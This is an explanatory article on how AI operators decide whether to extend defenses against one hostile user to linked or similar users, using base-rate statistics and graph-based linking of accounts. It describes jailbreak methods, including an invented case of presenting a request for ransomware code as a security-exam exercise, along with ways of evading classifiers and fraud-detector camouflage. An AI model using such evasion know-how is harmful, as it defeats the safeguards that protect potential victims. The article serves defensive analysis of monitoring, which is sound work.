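# Should AI defenses against one hostile user extend to similar users?

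## What does it mean for a defense against one user to reach others?

When a company that runs an AI service (an operator) catches someone using it to do harm, it can act against that person alone. It can also restrict similar users, such as accounts that seem to have the same owner, colleagues, everyone behind the same network address, everyone of the same nationality, or anyone who words a request in a similar way. Covering more users usually makes a defense harder to evade, but it also restricts more people who have done nothing wrong. How far an operator should go depends on what it can infer about one person from another's conduct, and on how much harm the misuse and the restrictions could each cause.

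A *hostile user* is a person or group that deliberately uses an AI service to cause harm, break its rules or defeat its safeguards. *Spillover* is any effect that a defense against one hostile user has on anyone else.

### An invented case

Suppose a software company gives its 300 employees a coding assistant. Each employee has a login, but the language model behind the assistant belongs to an outside operator, and the company has a single organization account with that operator. Someone using one of the logins asks for a program that would break into a hospital's network and lock its files. The model refuses. The person then presents the request as an exercise for a security exam and gets part of the code before an automated filter stops the exchange and alerts the operator.

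The operator now has to choose a *unit of enforcement*, the thing a defense acts on. The table lists these units roughly from smallest to largest.

| Unit of enforcement | What the operator could do | Who else would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Withhold the answer to one message | Nobody |
| Conversation | Close the whole exchange | Nobody, unless colleagues share the thread |
| Account | Block the login | The employee who owns it, if a thief was using it |
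| Organization | Suspend the software company | The other 299 employees |
| Set of linked accounts | Suspend every account that seems to have the same owner, for instance because one card paid for them all | Nobody if the links are right; a spouse or a stranger if they are wrong |
| Group with a trait | Restrict everyone on the same network, or everyone of the same nationality | Anything from a household to millions of people |
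| All users | Change the filter so that it blocks similar requests from anybody | Everyone with an innocent reason to ask something similar |

The order is only rough, because an account doesn't always correspond to one person. Forty linked accounts may all belong to one person, while the one organization account here covers 300 people. A measure applied to a larger unit also isn't always harsher. A filter change that applies to every user may not affect most of them and may block one answer for a few, whereas blocking a single account can make its owner lose months of work.

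Sometimes the operator cannot limit a defense to a single user. In the invented case, the requests of all 300 employees arrive under one organization's name, and the operator can single out one employee only if the software company marks who sent each request. It can do this with a *safety identifier*, a stable code that an application sends with each request so that the AI provider can identify the end user. *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer documentation page from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that an entire organization may temporarily lose access over suspicious activity if it doesn't send these codes. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also invites applications to send scrambled user IDs so that it can pinpoint violations without learning names. Whether the other 299 employees keep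 their access could therefore depend on a technical decision the software company made long before the incident.

### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

The exam story is a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the word for an attack by a system's own user meant to circumvent restrictions on the model's outputs, so it also covers failed attempts. Jailbreaks are possible because of how developers teach models to refuse. Safety training changes a model's surface behavior but leaves its underlying abilities in place, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A model that refuses a blunt request may therefore comply when somebody rephrases it, breaks it into steps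 or puts it in a different setting.

Operators add a second layer for this reason. A *safety classifier* is a smaller automated system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Many classifiers score how likely each text is to be harmful, and the developer sets the score needed to trigger action. Some operators use a *fallback*, sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

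A defense usually reaches all users through classifiers. In a recent Anthropic design, a lightweight check on the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. The system adds about 1% to the computation required. Most users will never notice it, and those who do are usually people whose ordinary work sounds alarming.

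Some defenses affect other users by design. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model include a "safety margin" around dangerous requests, and only requests that look very clearly safe fall outside it. The company acknowledges that the margin covers many benign uses it would prefer to allow, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A user can therefore be denied an answer even when the operator does not suspect them at all.

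### Three kinds of similarity

"Similar users" can mean several different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Accounts are similar by *shared controller* when the same person or group runs them. In the invented case, the person who asked for the attack code might have a private account with the same operator, paid for with the same card. If the operator is right that the same person runs both accounts, suspending the private one affects nobody new, and whatever justified blocking the work login very likely justifies this too. The remaining dispute is factual, about whether one person really does run both accounts and how sure the operator is.

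*Shared trait* is similarity between separate people, such as the same network address, employer, nationality or profession. The 299 colleagues share an employer with the hostile user. The operator may be certain that all 300 people work for one company and still know almost nothing about what the other 299 intend. Restricting them is justified only if people with this trait are hostile much more often than others. That might be true of a company set up as a front for attacks, but not of an ordinary employer. Even where it is true, one can object that most people in the group did nothing and that people can seldom change a trait like nationality.

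*Shared technique* means that requests use the same method of attack, whoever sends them. For example, a stranger reads about the exam story in a forum and pastes it in. The stranger has no connection with the first hostile user, but the operator can still block the method because doing so requires no view about the person. The case for a block depends on whether the method will spread and how many innocent requests look like it, such as those from students who really are preparing for a security exam.

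Some jailbreaks spread much more readily than others. In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic scores each one partly on "breadth", the number of distinct offensive tasks it unlocks, and on "discoverability", how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher reported in confidence, gets zero. The case for changing the filter for everyone is much stronger when a jailbreak is broad and public than when it is narrow and was found and privately reported by one person.

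The same observation can point to more than one kind of similarity. Two accounts that share a network address may belong to one person with two logins or to two people in the same office. The operator can see the address but has to infer who controls the accounts, and if it wrongly concludes that one person controls both, it will punish a bystander.

### Counting the mistakes

A *false positive* is an innocent user or request that a defense treats as hostile. A *false negative* is a hostile one that it lets through. Wording alone produces many false positives. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which a model may refuse because "shoot" also appears in questions about how to shoot someone. Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to the stock refusal sentences in safety-training data, which encourage models to rely on superficial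 cues. When they trained models only on the reasons for refusing, false refusals fell and safety stayed at a comparable level. So at least some false positives come from poor training and can be reduced without much loss of safety.

Others would remain even with better training, because hostile users are rare. If a service has 1,000 users and 10 are hostile, the *base rate*, the share of all users who are hostile, is 1%. A filter might flag 8 of the 10 hostile users and 40 of the 990 innocent ones. It would treat 958 of the 1,000 users correctly, but only 8 of the 48 users it flagged would be hostile. Its *precision*, the share of flagged users who are hostile, would be one in six. The other 40 flagged users would be false positives, and the two hostile users it missed would be false negatives.

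Now suppose that only 2 of the 1,000 users are hostile and the filter works as well as before. It will still flag about 40 innocent people, but only one or two hostile ones, so its precision drops to about 4%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relation between precision and the share of users who are hostile. Hostile users are presumably rare on most large services, so an operator that knows only how often its filter is right about users overall knows very little about how many of the users it flags are hostile.

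Extending a defense can produce *collateral false positives*, which are innocent users restricted because they resemble or are linked to a hostile one. Suspending the whole software company flags all 300 employees because of one person's conduct. Precision, the share of flagged users who are hostile, is one in 300 if one employee is hostile and zero if a thief had stolen the login.

### Too narrow or too wide

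Blocking one account may not stop an attacker, because the same person can open another. OpenAI warns application developers that its blocks on individual users work only if the application stops those users from opening new accounts. Attackers may also avoid being blocked in the first place. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), they can get around classifiers by splitting a malicious task into steps that each look benign, or by distributing the requests over several accounts. An operator that examines each account separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes some monitoring that goes beyond single prompts and individual accounts, because some abuse becomes visible only in aggregate.

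The other part of this worry is that people will copy the attack. NIST lists two basic responses to an attack of this kind: act against the user, for example with a ban, or repair the weakness that the user exploited. In the invented case, banning the person doesn't stop the exam story from working for the next person who tries it. If the operator only repairs the weakness, a person who wanted to attack a hospital is free to look for another trick. Anthropic is concerned enough about copying that it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. When the possible harm is an attack on a hospital, an operator can reasonably prefer inconveniencing many people to letting one attacker through.

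A wide defense, however, punishes people who did nothing. The 299 colleagues lose a tool they use for work, and it is hard to see how they could prove their innocence when nobody has accused them of an act. In security work, the people whose requests look most like an attacker's are often the people who defend against attackers. The ability to find a weakness in a network helps both attackers and defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and abuse monitoring can flag benign research. OpenAI likewise concedes that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. If the hospital's own security staff can no longer get help testing their network, the wide defense has made the hospital a little less safe.

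No filter setting can fully prevent both missed harmful behavior and refusals of harmless queries. The Frontier Model Forum describes an inherent tradeoff between recall (the share of harmful behavior that a system catches) and precision, because systems that catch more also tend to refuse more harmless queries. The Forum also observes that developers who keep patching jailbreaks can end up with models that decline legitimate requests, such as medical questions. Better detection makes this tradeoff less severe but doesn't eliminate it.

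An operator has some freedom in how it treats the people it flags. It can use a *graduated response*, a set of measures that become more severe as the evidence gets stronger. OpenAI, for instance, may delay an answer while it runs further checks on a user who might be breaking its rules, and it reserves a complete block for violations it is highly confident about. This matters for spillover because the harm a false positive does depends on the measure applied. If the operator in the invented case delayed answers to all 300 employees for a few seconds while it ran an extra check, hardly anyone would complain, but a week's suspension on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

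## When does one user's abuse say anything about another?

An operator that has caught one hostile user needs to estimate how likely each of the people around that user is to be hostile too, then decide whether that likelihood is high enough to justify the measure it has in mind. Probability theory works fairly well for the estimate. The decision also depends on how bad it would be to act against a harmless user or miss a hostile one, and the calculation is only as good as the values the operator assigns to those mistakes.

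### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If something has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give the rule in the form doctors use for test results:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

For an operator, the likelihood ratio is how often a piece of evidence appears among hostile users divided by how often it appears among innocent ones.

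Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are hostile, and that 5% of the hostile users and 0.5% of the innocent ones share some trait, such as the same internet provider. That makes 50 hostile users and 4,995 innocent ones with the trait. Hostile users are ten times as likely as innocent ones to have it, but it raises the chance that a user is hostile only from 0.1% to about 1%. The other 99% of users with the trait have done nothing. A defense based on the trait would also miss 950 of the 1,000 hostile users.

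Evidence that two accounts belong to the same person can be far stronger. Suppose the operator catches somebody who secretly runs 15 other accounts, and searches the service's million accounts for signs of a shared controller, such as a common device or payment card. The search flags 12 of the 15, along with 10 accounts that belong to strangers, so 55% of the flagged accounts are the abuser's. Although the abuser's accounts are rare, more than half of the flags are correct because the search flags 80% of those accounts and only one in 100,000 unrelated ones, a likelihood ratio of about 80,000.

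A second signal might then keep 10 of the 12 and only 1 of the 10 strangers, which raises the precision to 10 in 11, or 91%. This works only if the two signals are independent, meaning that a stranger who set off the first is no more likely than any other stranger to set off the second. A shared card and a shared home address are not independent, because a married couple would set off both. If the second signal kept 9 of the 10 strangers, the precision would be 53%, slightly worse than before, but an operator that assumed the signals were independent would still believe it was 91%.

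### Rare attacks and false alarms

Security researchers ran into this problem long before AI services existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who overlook how rare the disease is and expect a chance near 99% commit the *base-rate fallacy*.

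Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught every intrusion but raised one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, the share would fall to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system much more than the ability to recognize attacks does. Axelsson also thinks, based on studies of people who run power stations and paper mills, that most of them would lose all faith in an alarm if half of its warnings were false.

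Some detectors that Axelsson reviewed raised between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, though a few came close to the target. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the base-rate fallacy persisted and that there was no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

Monitors for AI systems have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for AI agents acting on instructions an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads. One detector does well on the usual measure, ranking a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions are attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts are correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.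 If 0.1% are attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts are correct. Developers can easily miss this because attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

Their test sessions were synthetic, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real service. The detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. An operator that extends a defense to people because they resemble an attacker is therefore probably relying on its detector where it is least accurate.

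Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports 81.5% precision for a detector of attacks spread over several messages. The test set contained 588 attacks in 10,654 conversations, or about 5.5%. The detector caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same two rates would give a precision of about 7%.

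*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict from the early steps of a series of actions that it will end in something unethical, puts the share of malicious queries in real use at roughly 8%. Even at that high rate, a detector that correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones would be wrong in more than half of its flags. The models tested tended to be good at either catching unethical cases or avoiding false alarms, but not both. At the 8% rate, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical cases, while Gemma 3 27B missed only 14% but was wrong in about two thirds of its flags.

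A single accuracy score can hide this difference. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated company for testing how well models spot malicious employees, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B got the same score for their verdicts, although DeepSeek had referred three people for further investigation and Llama had referred forty-one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) suggests a more useful comparison, which is to limit the share of harmless traffic that a monitor may stop or escalate to what an operator can tolerate, always a small share, and count how many attacks the monitor catches within that limit.

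All of these calculations need a base rate, which an operator cannot take directly from its own flags. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) estimates how often people mistreat chatbots, counting jailbreak attempts as mistreatment. Detectors flagged 3.00% of user messages, but the estimate fell to 0.90% after the researchers checked how often the flags were right and corrected for the errors. In one category, a list of hateful words, only 1.3% of flags were right. An operator that used the raw figure would overestimate the base rate more than threefold.

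In 2026 Anthropic searched for hostile users among about 50,000 outside contractors, after discovering that its bioweapon filters had not run on their traffic for eleven months. The contractors had exchanged some 133 million messages with its models in that time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a Claude model checked every message they had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to test it. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The population searched apparently included hardly any hostile users, and if Anthropic had suspended everyone the model flagged, it would mostly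 have suspended its own staff and testers. It could avoid that because it knew who they were and what they were working on, which an operator seldom knows about its customers.

### One offender and the rest of the group

In the shared internet provider example, the operator knew how common the trait was among hostile users and among innocent ones. Often an operator knows only that one member of a group is hostile, and wants to judge whether the others are too.

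One simple model gives each group its own hostile rate, which the operator doesn't know. A *Beta distribution* is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. It has two parameters, a and b, which work roughly like counts of the hostile and innocent members the operator has already seen, and its average is a/(a + b). If the operator checks one member at random and that person proves hostile, a goes up by one. The chance that a second member is hostile is then

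(a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

Two hypothetical operators both believe that the average group has a hostile rate of 0.1%. The first describes its beliefs with Beta(1, 999), the second with Beta(0.01, 9.99). Each checks one member of a group and finds a hostile user. Although they started with the same average and saw the same evidence, the first now puts the chance that another member is hostile at 0.2%, and the second puts it at 9.2%, about 46 times as high.

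The two operators differ in how much they expect hostile users to cluster. The first thinks groups are much alike, and that only about one in 23,000 has a rate of hostile users above 1%. The second thinks about 90% of groups have a rate below one in a million, while about 2% have a rate above 1%. For the second operator, finding an offender is a strong sign that the offender's group is one of the few with a high rate.

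The number ρ = 1/(a + b + 1) measures the clustering on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is the average hostile rate and one member of a group is known to be hostile, the chance that a second member is hostile is m + ρ(1 − m). When m is small, this is roughly m + ρ, so one offender raises the chance for each other member by about ρ. At ρ = 1 every group is either entirely hostile or entirely innocent, as with accounts that share a controller. A company set up as a front for attackers would have a ρ close to 1, while an ordinary employer or a whole nationality would presumably have one close to 0.

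An operator could estimate ρ from its own records. It would have to check random members of many groups and count how often a second member was hostile when the first was. Without this kind of evidence, the operator can only guess at ρ, the quantity that matters most.

The formula also fails if the operator notices a group only because it contains an offender. Suppose every group has 1,000 members, and the operator picks out every group with at least one known offender. If hostile users are spread as the first operator believes, about half of all groups qualify, and the chance that any other member of such a group is hostile is still 0.1%. With the second operator's clustering, the chance is about 2.1%, well short of 9.2%. This chance is lower because a random check is more likely to find an offender in a group that has many. A group with 90 offenders is 90 times as likely to produce one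 in a random check as a group with a single offender, but the operator is certain to pick out both.

Large groups are especially easy to misjudge in this way. Among a million people, there will nearly always be someone who has abused an AI service, so finding one is little evidence about the other 999,999. If the service monitors everyone, the others have had the same chance of being caught, and it counts in their favor that the operator hasn't caught them.

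Two further mistakes add to the bias. The first is to search after the event through every group the offender belongs to. These include an employer, a city, a profession and the users of a particular browser, and with so many groups, one will probably seem to have too many offenders just by chance. The second is to count the offender who prompted the search. In the earlier example, one hostile user among the software company's 300 employees is a rate of 0.33%, more than three times the invented service's 0.1%, even if the other 299 are innocent. A fairer estimate leaves out the original offender.

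### How much suspicion is enough?

Suppose the operator now has a reasonable estimate p of the chance that a certain user is hostile. Let C be the cost that a measure imposes on an innocent person, and H the harm it prevents if the person is hostile. On average, acting against such a user does (1 − p)C of damage and prevents pH of harm. Acting is worthwhile if pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

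p > C/(C + H)

Nixon and colleagues trace this rule in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it almost fifty years earlier to work out how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before starting treatment. In their version, C is the harm from treating a healthy patient and H is the benefit of treating a sick one. The table's units and values are invented, and only the ratio of C to H affects the result.

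| Measure | C | H | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild friction, such as an extra check | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Ban against ordinary abuse | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Ban against catastrophic harm | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

These thresholds produce sensible results for ordinary abuse. An account flagged by the single link signal, at 55%, barely qualifies for a ban, and many operators would want the second signal before banning it. People in the strongly clustered group, at 9.2%, would face an extra check but no ban. Users who share an internet provider, at 1%, would face neither.

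An operator that can't put figures on C and H can use the rule in reverse, as Nixon and colleagues suggest for doctors. It divides the chance that the person is innocent by the chance that they are hostile, then asks whether missing a hostile user would be at least that many times as bad as acting against an innocent one. For the internet provider, the ratio is about 100. Few people would consider missing a spammer 100 times as bad as wrongly banning someone, but most would probably say that about missing someone who is building a weapon that could kill thousands.

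### Should the operator ban the whole 1% group?

By the formula, with the values in the last row of the table, the operator should ban all 5,045 people who share the internet provider, of whom 4,995 are innocent. The ban would prevent 500,000 units of harm, about twice the 249,750 units of damage it would cause.

It depends heavily on H, though. If H were 50,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would fall just below 0.1%, the base rate of the whole service, and the operator should ban all million accounts. Nobody can estimate the harm of a catastrophe precisely enough to rule out 50,000. A company may sometimes be right to withdraw a dangerous capability from everyone, but that decision doesn't depend on which internet provider a user has.

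H also has to be the harm that the ban *prevents*, which can be much less than the harm somebody threatens. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about medicine. Its formula includes the effectiveness of the treatment, so a less effective treatment needs a more certain diagnosis. In the invented case, the argument for the ban fails if bans prevent less than half of the harm. That might well happen if a determined attacker can open a new account through another internet provider.

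The 50 hostile users are also unlikely to all be potential mass murderers. The base rate counts everyone who deliberately breaks the rules, and most of them presumably want something much less dangerous. If only one in a hundred would otherwise cause the catastrophe, and the lesser harms are small enough to ignore, the average harm prevented per hostile user falls from 10,000 to 100, and the threshold rises to 33%. Combining the probability of *any* abuse with the harm from the *worst* abuse is an easy mistake to make, and it always favors the wider defense.

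A ban that passes these tests must still be better than the alternatives, because the formula compares it only with doing nothing. Suppose an extra check harms an innocent person by 1 unit instead of 50 and prevents 90% of the harm from hostile users. Replacing the check with a ban then prevents another 1,000 units of harm per hostile user but adds 49 per innocent one. The ban is better only if p is above about 4.7%, so the 1% group should get the check instead.

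Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is one such measure. Security professionals can apply by giving details of their organization and describing their work, and they have to pass an identity check. An operator can also withhold the dangerous answers and leave the accounts alone. Anthropic's larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 follows the same logic as the last row of the table, but there an innocent user loses one answer, and a C that small makes a very low threshold much easier to defend.

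Waiting for more evidence may be the least burdensome measure. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes users as its unit of analysis. So few of them are hackers that acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Whether an operator can wait depends on the kind of attack. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system, so it looks for patterns of prolonged misuse. With that much time, an operator can usually get a second signal before it bans anyone, but it has less time if a single answer would be enough to do the damage.

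It is also unclear whether harms to different people may be added up at all. In medicine, the patient who risks the side effects is mostly the one who may benefit, and can be asked. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much the patient minds the side effects compared with the disease. When an operator bans 4,995 innocent people to stop 50 hostile ones, the banned users are harmed, without having agreed to it, to protect possible victims who are mostly other people. Their losses can be given extra weight, but the mathematics doesn't determine how much. If each unit of harm to an innocent person counts ten times, the threshold for the catastrophic case rises from 0.5% to 4.8%, and the 1% group is not banned.

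Refusing to add up burdens across people is hard to defend, since every filter makes mistakes and an operator that could never burden one person to protect another could not run any filter. Comparing people one at a time doesn't favor the banned users either. Losing an account is a smaller loss than being killed, so if the ban would save a life and nothing milder would, each banned user has a weaker complaint than the person who would otherwise die. Their case against the ban is much stronger when the benefit is speculative or when the operator could have used an extra check. It is stronger still if the same people bear the burden each time, as they will when the operator selects them by a trait they can't change. Many people object to that kind of selection regardless of the statistics.

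## How do platforms tell that several accounts belong to one abuser?

The case for acting against "similar users" is strongest when they are all one person, because the operator then has the same reason to ban every account. But the operator first has to use traces such as payment cards, devices and the timing of requests to infer that one person controls them all.

Insurers have a similar problem. Fraudulent claims often come from organized groups that stage accidents, or from the same people claiming on several policies, as Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inductive Inference of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees on Graphs for Insurance Fraud Detection*. Software that treats each claim separately is poorly suited to finding these groups, so researchers have turned to methods that also examine the connections between claims.

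### From shared details to a suspicion score

These methods represent accounts as points in a *graph* and link two accounts if they share something, such as a card, a device, a home address or a habit of sending requests at the same times. Each link gets a weight, which should be higher for things that unrelated people seldom share. A shared phone should get a high weight, but a shared network address should get a low one or none, because two people in the same place can have the same address (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022, *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*).

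The system then marks the accounts that investigators have already confirmed as abusive. It raises the suspicion scores of the accounts linked to them, then spreads part of those scores to the next accounts along. This is called *guilt-by-association scoring*, and Vandervorst and colleagues report that it has proved particularly effective against insurance fraud. Finally, the operator sets a threshold and bans or investigates the accounts that score above it.

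One simple rule for spreading the suspicion is

s(i) = Σ w(i, j) s(j) / (1 + Σ w(i, j))

Here s(i) is the score of account i, w(i, j) is the weight of its link to account j, and both sums run over all the accounts linked to i. Confirmed abusers keep a score of 1. The rule gives every other account a weighted average of its neighbors' scores, and the extra 1 in the denominator pulls that average toward zero. As a result, a single weak link to an abuser leaves an account's score low, but several strong links can raise it substantially.

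Suppose an operator has banned account A for abuse. Four other accounts have some connection to it:

- B, the abuser's second account, shares a phone and a recovery email address with A.
- C, the abuser's third account, shares a payment card with B.
- D belongs to the abuser's spouse, who has done nothing wrong. It shares a different payment card and a home address with A.
- E belongs to a friend of the spouse who once logged in on the spouse's laptop.

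If each shared detail adds 1 to the weight of a link, A's links to B and to the spouse each have weight 2, and the links from B to C and from the spouse to the friend each have weight 1. A starts with a score of 1 and everyone else with 0. In the first round, B and the spouse each get 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. In the second, C gets half of B's score, or 0.25, and the friend gets the same from the spouse. In later rounds, the scores of C and the friend also raise those of B and the spouse, and the scores settle at 0.57 for B and the spouse and 0.29 for C and the friend.

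An abuser with two spare accounts, B and C, produces exactly the same pattern of links as an abuser with a spouse who has a friend. Any threshold that catches B also catches the spouse, and any that catches C catches the friend too. No threshold can separate the two cases, so the operator needs a different kind of evidence.

The timing of requests could help distinguish the abuser's accounts from other people's. Suppose A, B and C repeatedly sent requests within the same few seconds. Family members rarely do that, so the operator adds 2 to the weight between each pair of these accounts. B's score rises to 0.77 and C's to 0.72, while the spouse's and the friend's scores don't change. A threshold of 0.65 now flags both of the abuser's remaining accounts and nobody else's.

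| Account | Who runs it | Shared details only | With timing | After B links itself to four strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The abuser (already banned) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | The abuser | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| C | The abuser | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| D | The spouse | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| E | The spouse's friend | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

These scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean there is a 77% chance that B belongs to the abuser. Different weights would have produced a different score. To learn what share of accounts above a threshold belong to abusers, the operator has to investigate a sample of them. It can then decide whether that share is high enough to justify a ban or only an extra check.

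Newer systems learn the rule from examples instead of using hand-chosen weights. *Identifying Linked Fraudulent Activities Using Graph Convolution Network* (Shrivastava and Pathan, 2021) describes a neural network that combines each account's own behavior, such as typing speed, with that of accounts up to three links away. In a test on an artificial graph of 34 accounts, 11 of them fraudulent, the network found 10 of the 11 and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 23, for a precision of 77%. But almost a third of those accounts were fraudulent. On a service where 1% are fraudulent, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%.

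### When linked accounts don't behave alike

All these methods assume that linked accounts tend to be of the same kind. Shrivastava and Pathan build this into their training data. When they label an account as fraudulent, they give its direct neighbors the same label, reasoning that each "has high probability of being fraudulent as well". The assumption is reasonable if criminals create accounts in bulk with a script, but much less so if the accounts are linked because people live together, share a work laptop or bought a used phone.

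It can also fail when the operator is right about who controlled the accounts. Shrivastava and Pathan want to catch account takeovers, in which one criminal breaks into many people's accounts. The accounts in such a cluster share a controller, but each belongs to a victim. Banning the cluster would punish those victims, so the operator should instead lock the accounts and return them to their owners.

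Abusers can also exploit the assumption that connected accounts are alike. In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe two kinds of disguise. In *feature camouflage*, fraudsters make their own behavior look ordinary. In *relation camouflage*, they connect to many honest accounts, so a system that averages over an account's neighbors finds mostly honest ones.

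The last column of the table shows how relation camouflage affects the simple rule. B now has a link of weight 1 to each of four strangers, who have no other links. B's score falls from 0.77 to 0.59 and C's from 0.72 to 0.63, so both are below the threshold of 0.65. A threshold of 0.58 would still separate them from the spouse, but an operator can't know that without knowing who runs the accounts. Each stranger's score rises from 0 to 0.29, the same as the friend's, although none of them did anything.

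Dou and colleagues responded with a detector called CARE-GNN, which uses information from only some of an account's neighbors. It first makes a rough prediction about each account from that account's own features, using what it learned from examples labeled by experts. It then compares the predictions for linked accounts and, for each type of link, keeps only the most similar neighbors. During training, it repeatedly raises or lowers the share it keeps by a small step, depending on whether the kept neighbors became more alike. After filtering the neighbors, it combines the information from the different types of link. On two real fraud datasets, CARE-GNN did better than the earlier detectors Dou and colleagues compared it with.

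This kind of filter should also help some innocent neighbors. If the spouse uses the service to plan meals and the abuser uses it to write malware, their accounts look so different that the system would probably ignore the link. The filter would help much less if the spouse worked in computer security.

Filtering hasn't made detectors immune to attack. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) simulated organized gangs in three settings: spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Each gang could add a limited number of new accounts and links to the graph to make the detector classify its existing fraudulent accounts as harmless. The gang knew the graph and some of the labels, but had to practice on a stand-in for the real detector. Choi and colleagues built a program, MonTi, that designs all the new accounts and their links together,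 so that they support each other as a gang's accounts would. MonTi beat earlier attack methods on five real-world graphs, and its targets included detectors built specifically to catch fraud.

Choi and colleagues studied gangs that hide their own members, but somebody could in principle use false links to frame an innocent user instead. Under the simple rule, an account whose only links are to three banned accounts, each link with a weight of 1, gets a score of 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 and crosses the threshold. An operator can make this harder by giving little weight to links that one side can create alone, such as a shared home address, since anybody can type in a stranger's address. Logging in from the stranger's phone is much harder. The operator can also require some evidence from an account's own conduct before banning it, which would protect the spouse too.

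An innocent user can contest a false link only if someone can identify the link that got them flagged. The detector that Vandervorst and colleagues built for insurers keeps each neighbor's details separate instead of blending them into one set of numbers, so an investigator can trace a prediction to a particular person or connection. It performed as well as or better than the leading alternatives, so this transparency apparently need not reduce accuracy.

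### Recognizing someone who comes back

Payment and device records make it easier to link accounts, but some platforms don't have them, and abusers can change their payment methods and devices. Operators can also compare how accounts behave. Much of the research uses Wikipedia, where volunteers investigate *sockpuppets* (accounts run by someone who also runs another) and keep public records of the results.

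Niverthi and colleagues took 19,395 groups of accounts that Wikipedia had identified and banned by March 2021. In each group, they looked for the first time someone had opened a new account after a ban, which gave them 8,551 pairs of old and new accounts. They compared these with pairs of unrelated accounts, using timing, the pages edited and writing style but no network addresses.

The typical evader returned within five days and edited some of the same pages. The average overlap was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no pages in common) to 1 (all of them), compared with 0.0001 for unrelated pairs of malicious accounts. About 32% of the new accounts lasted longer than the old ones, and their owners generally used more restrained language than before.

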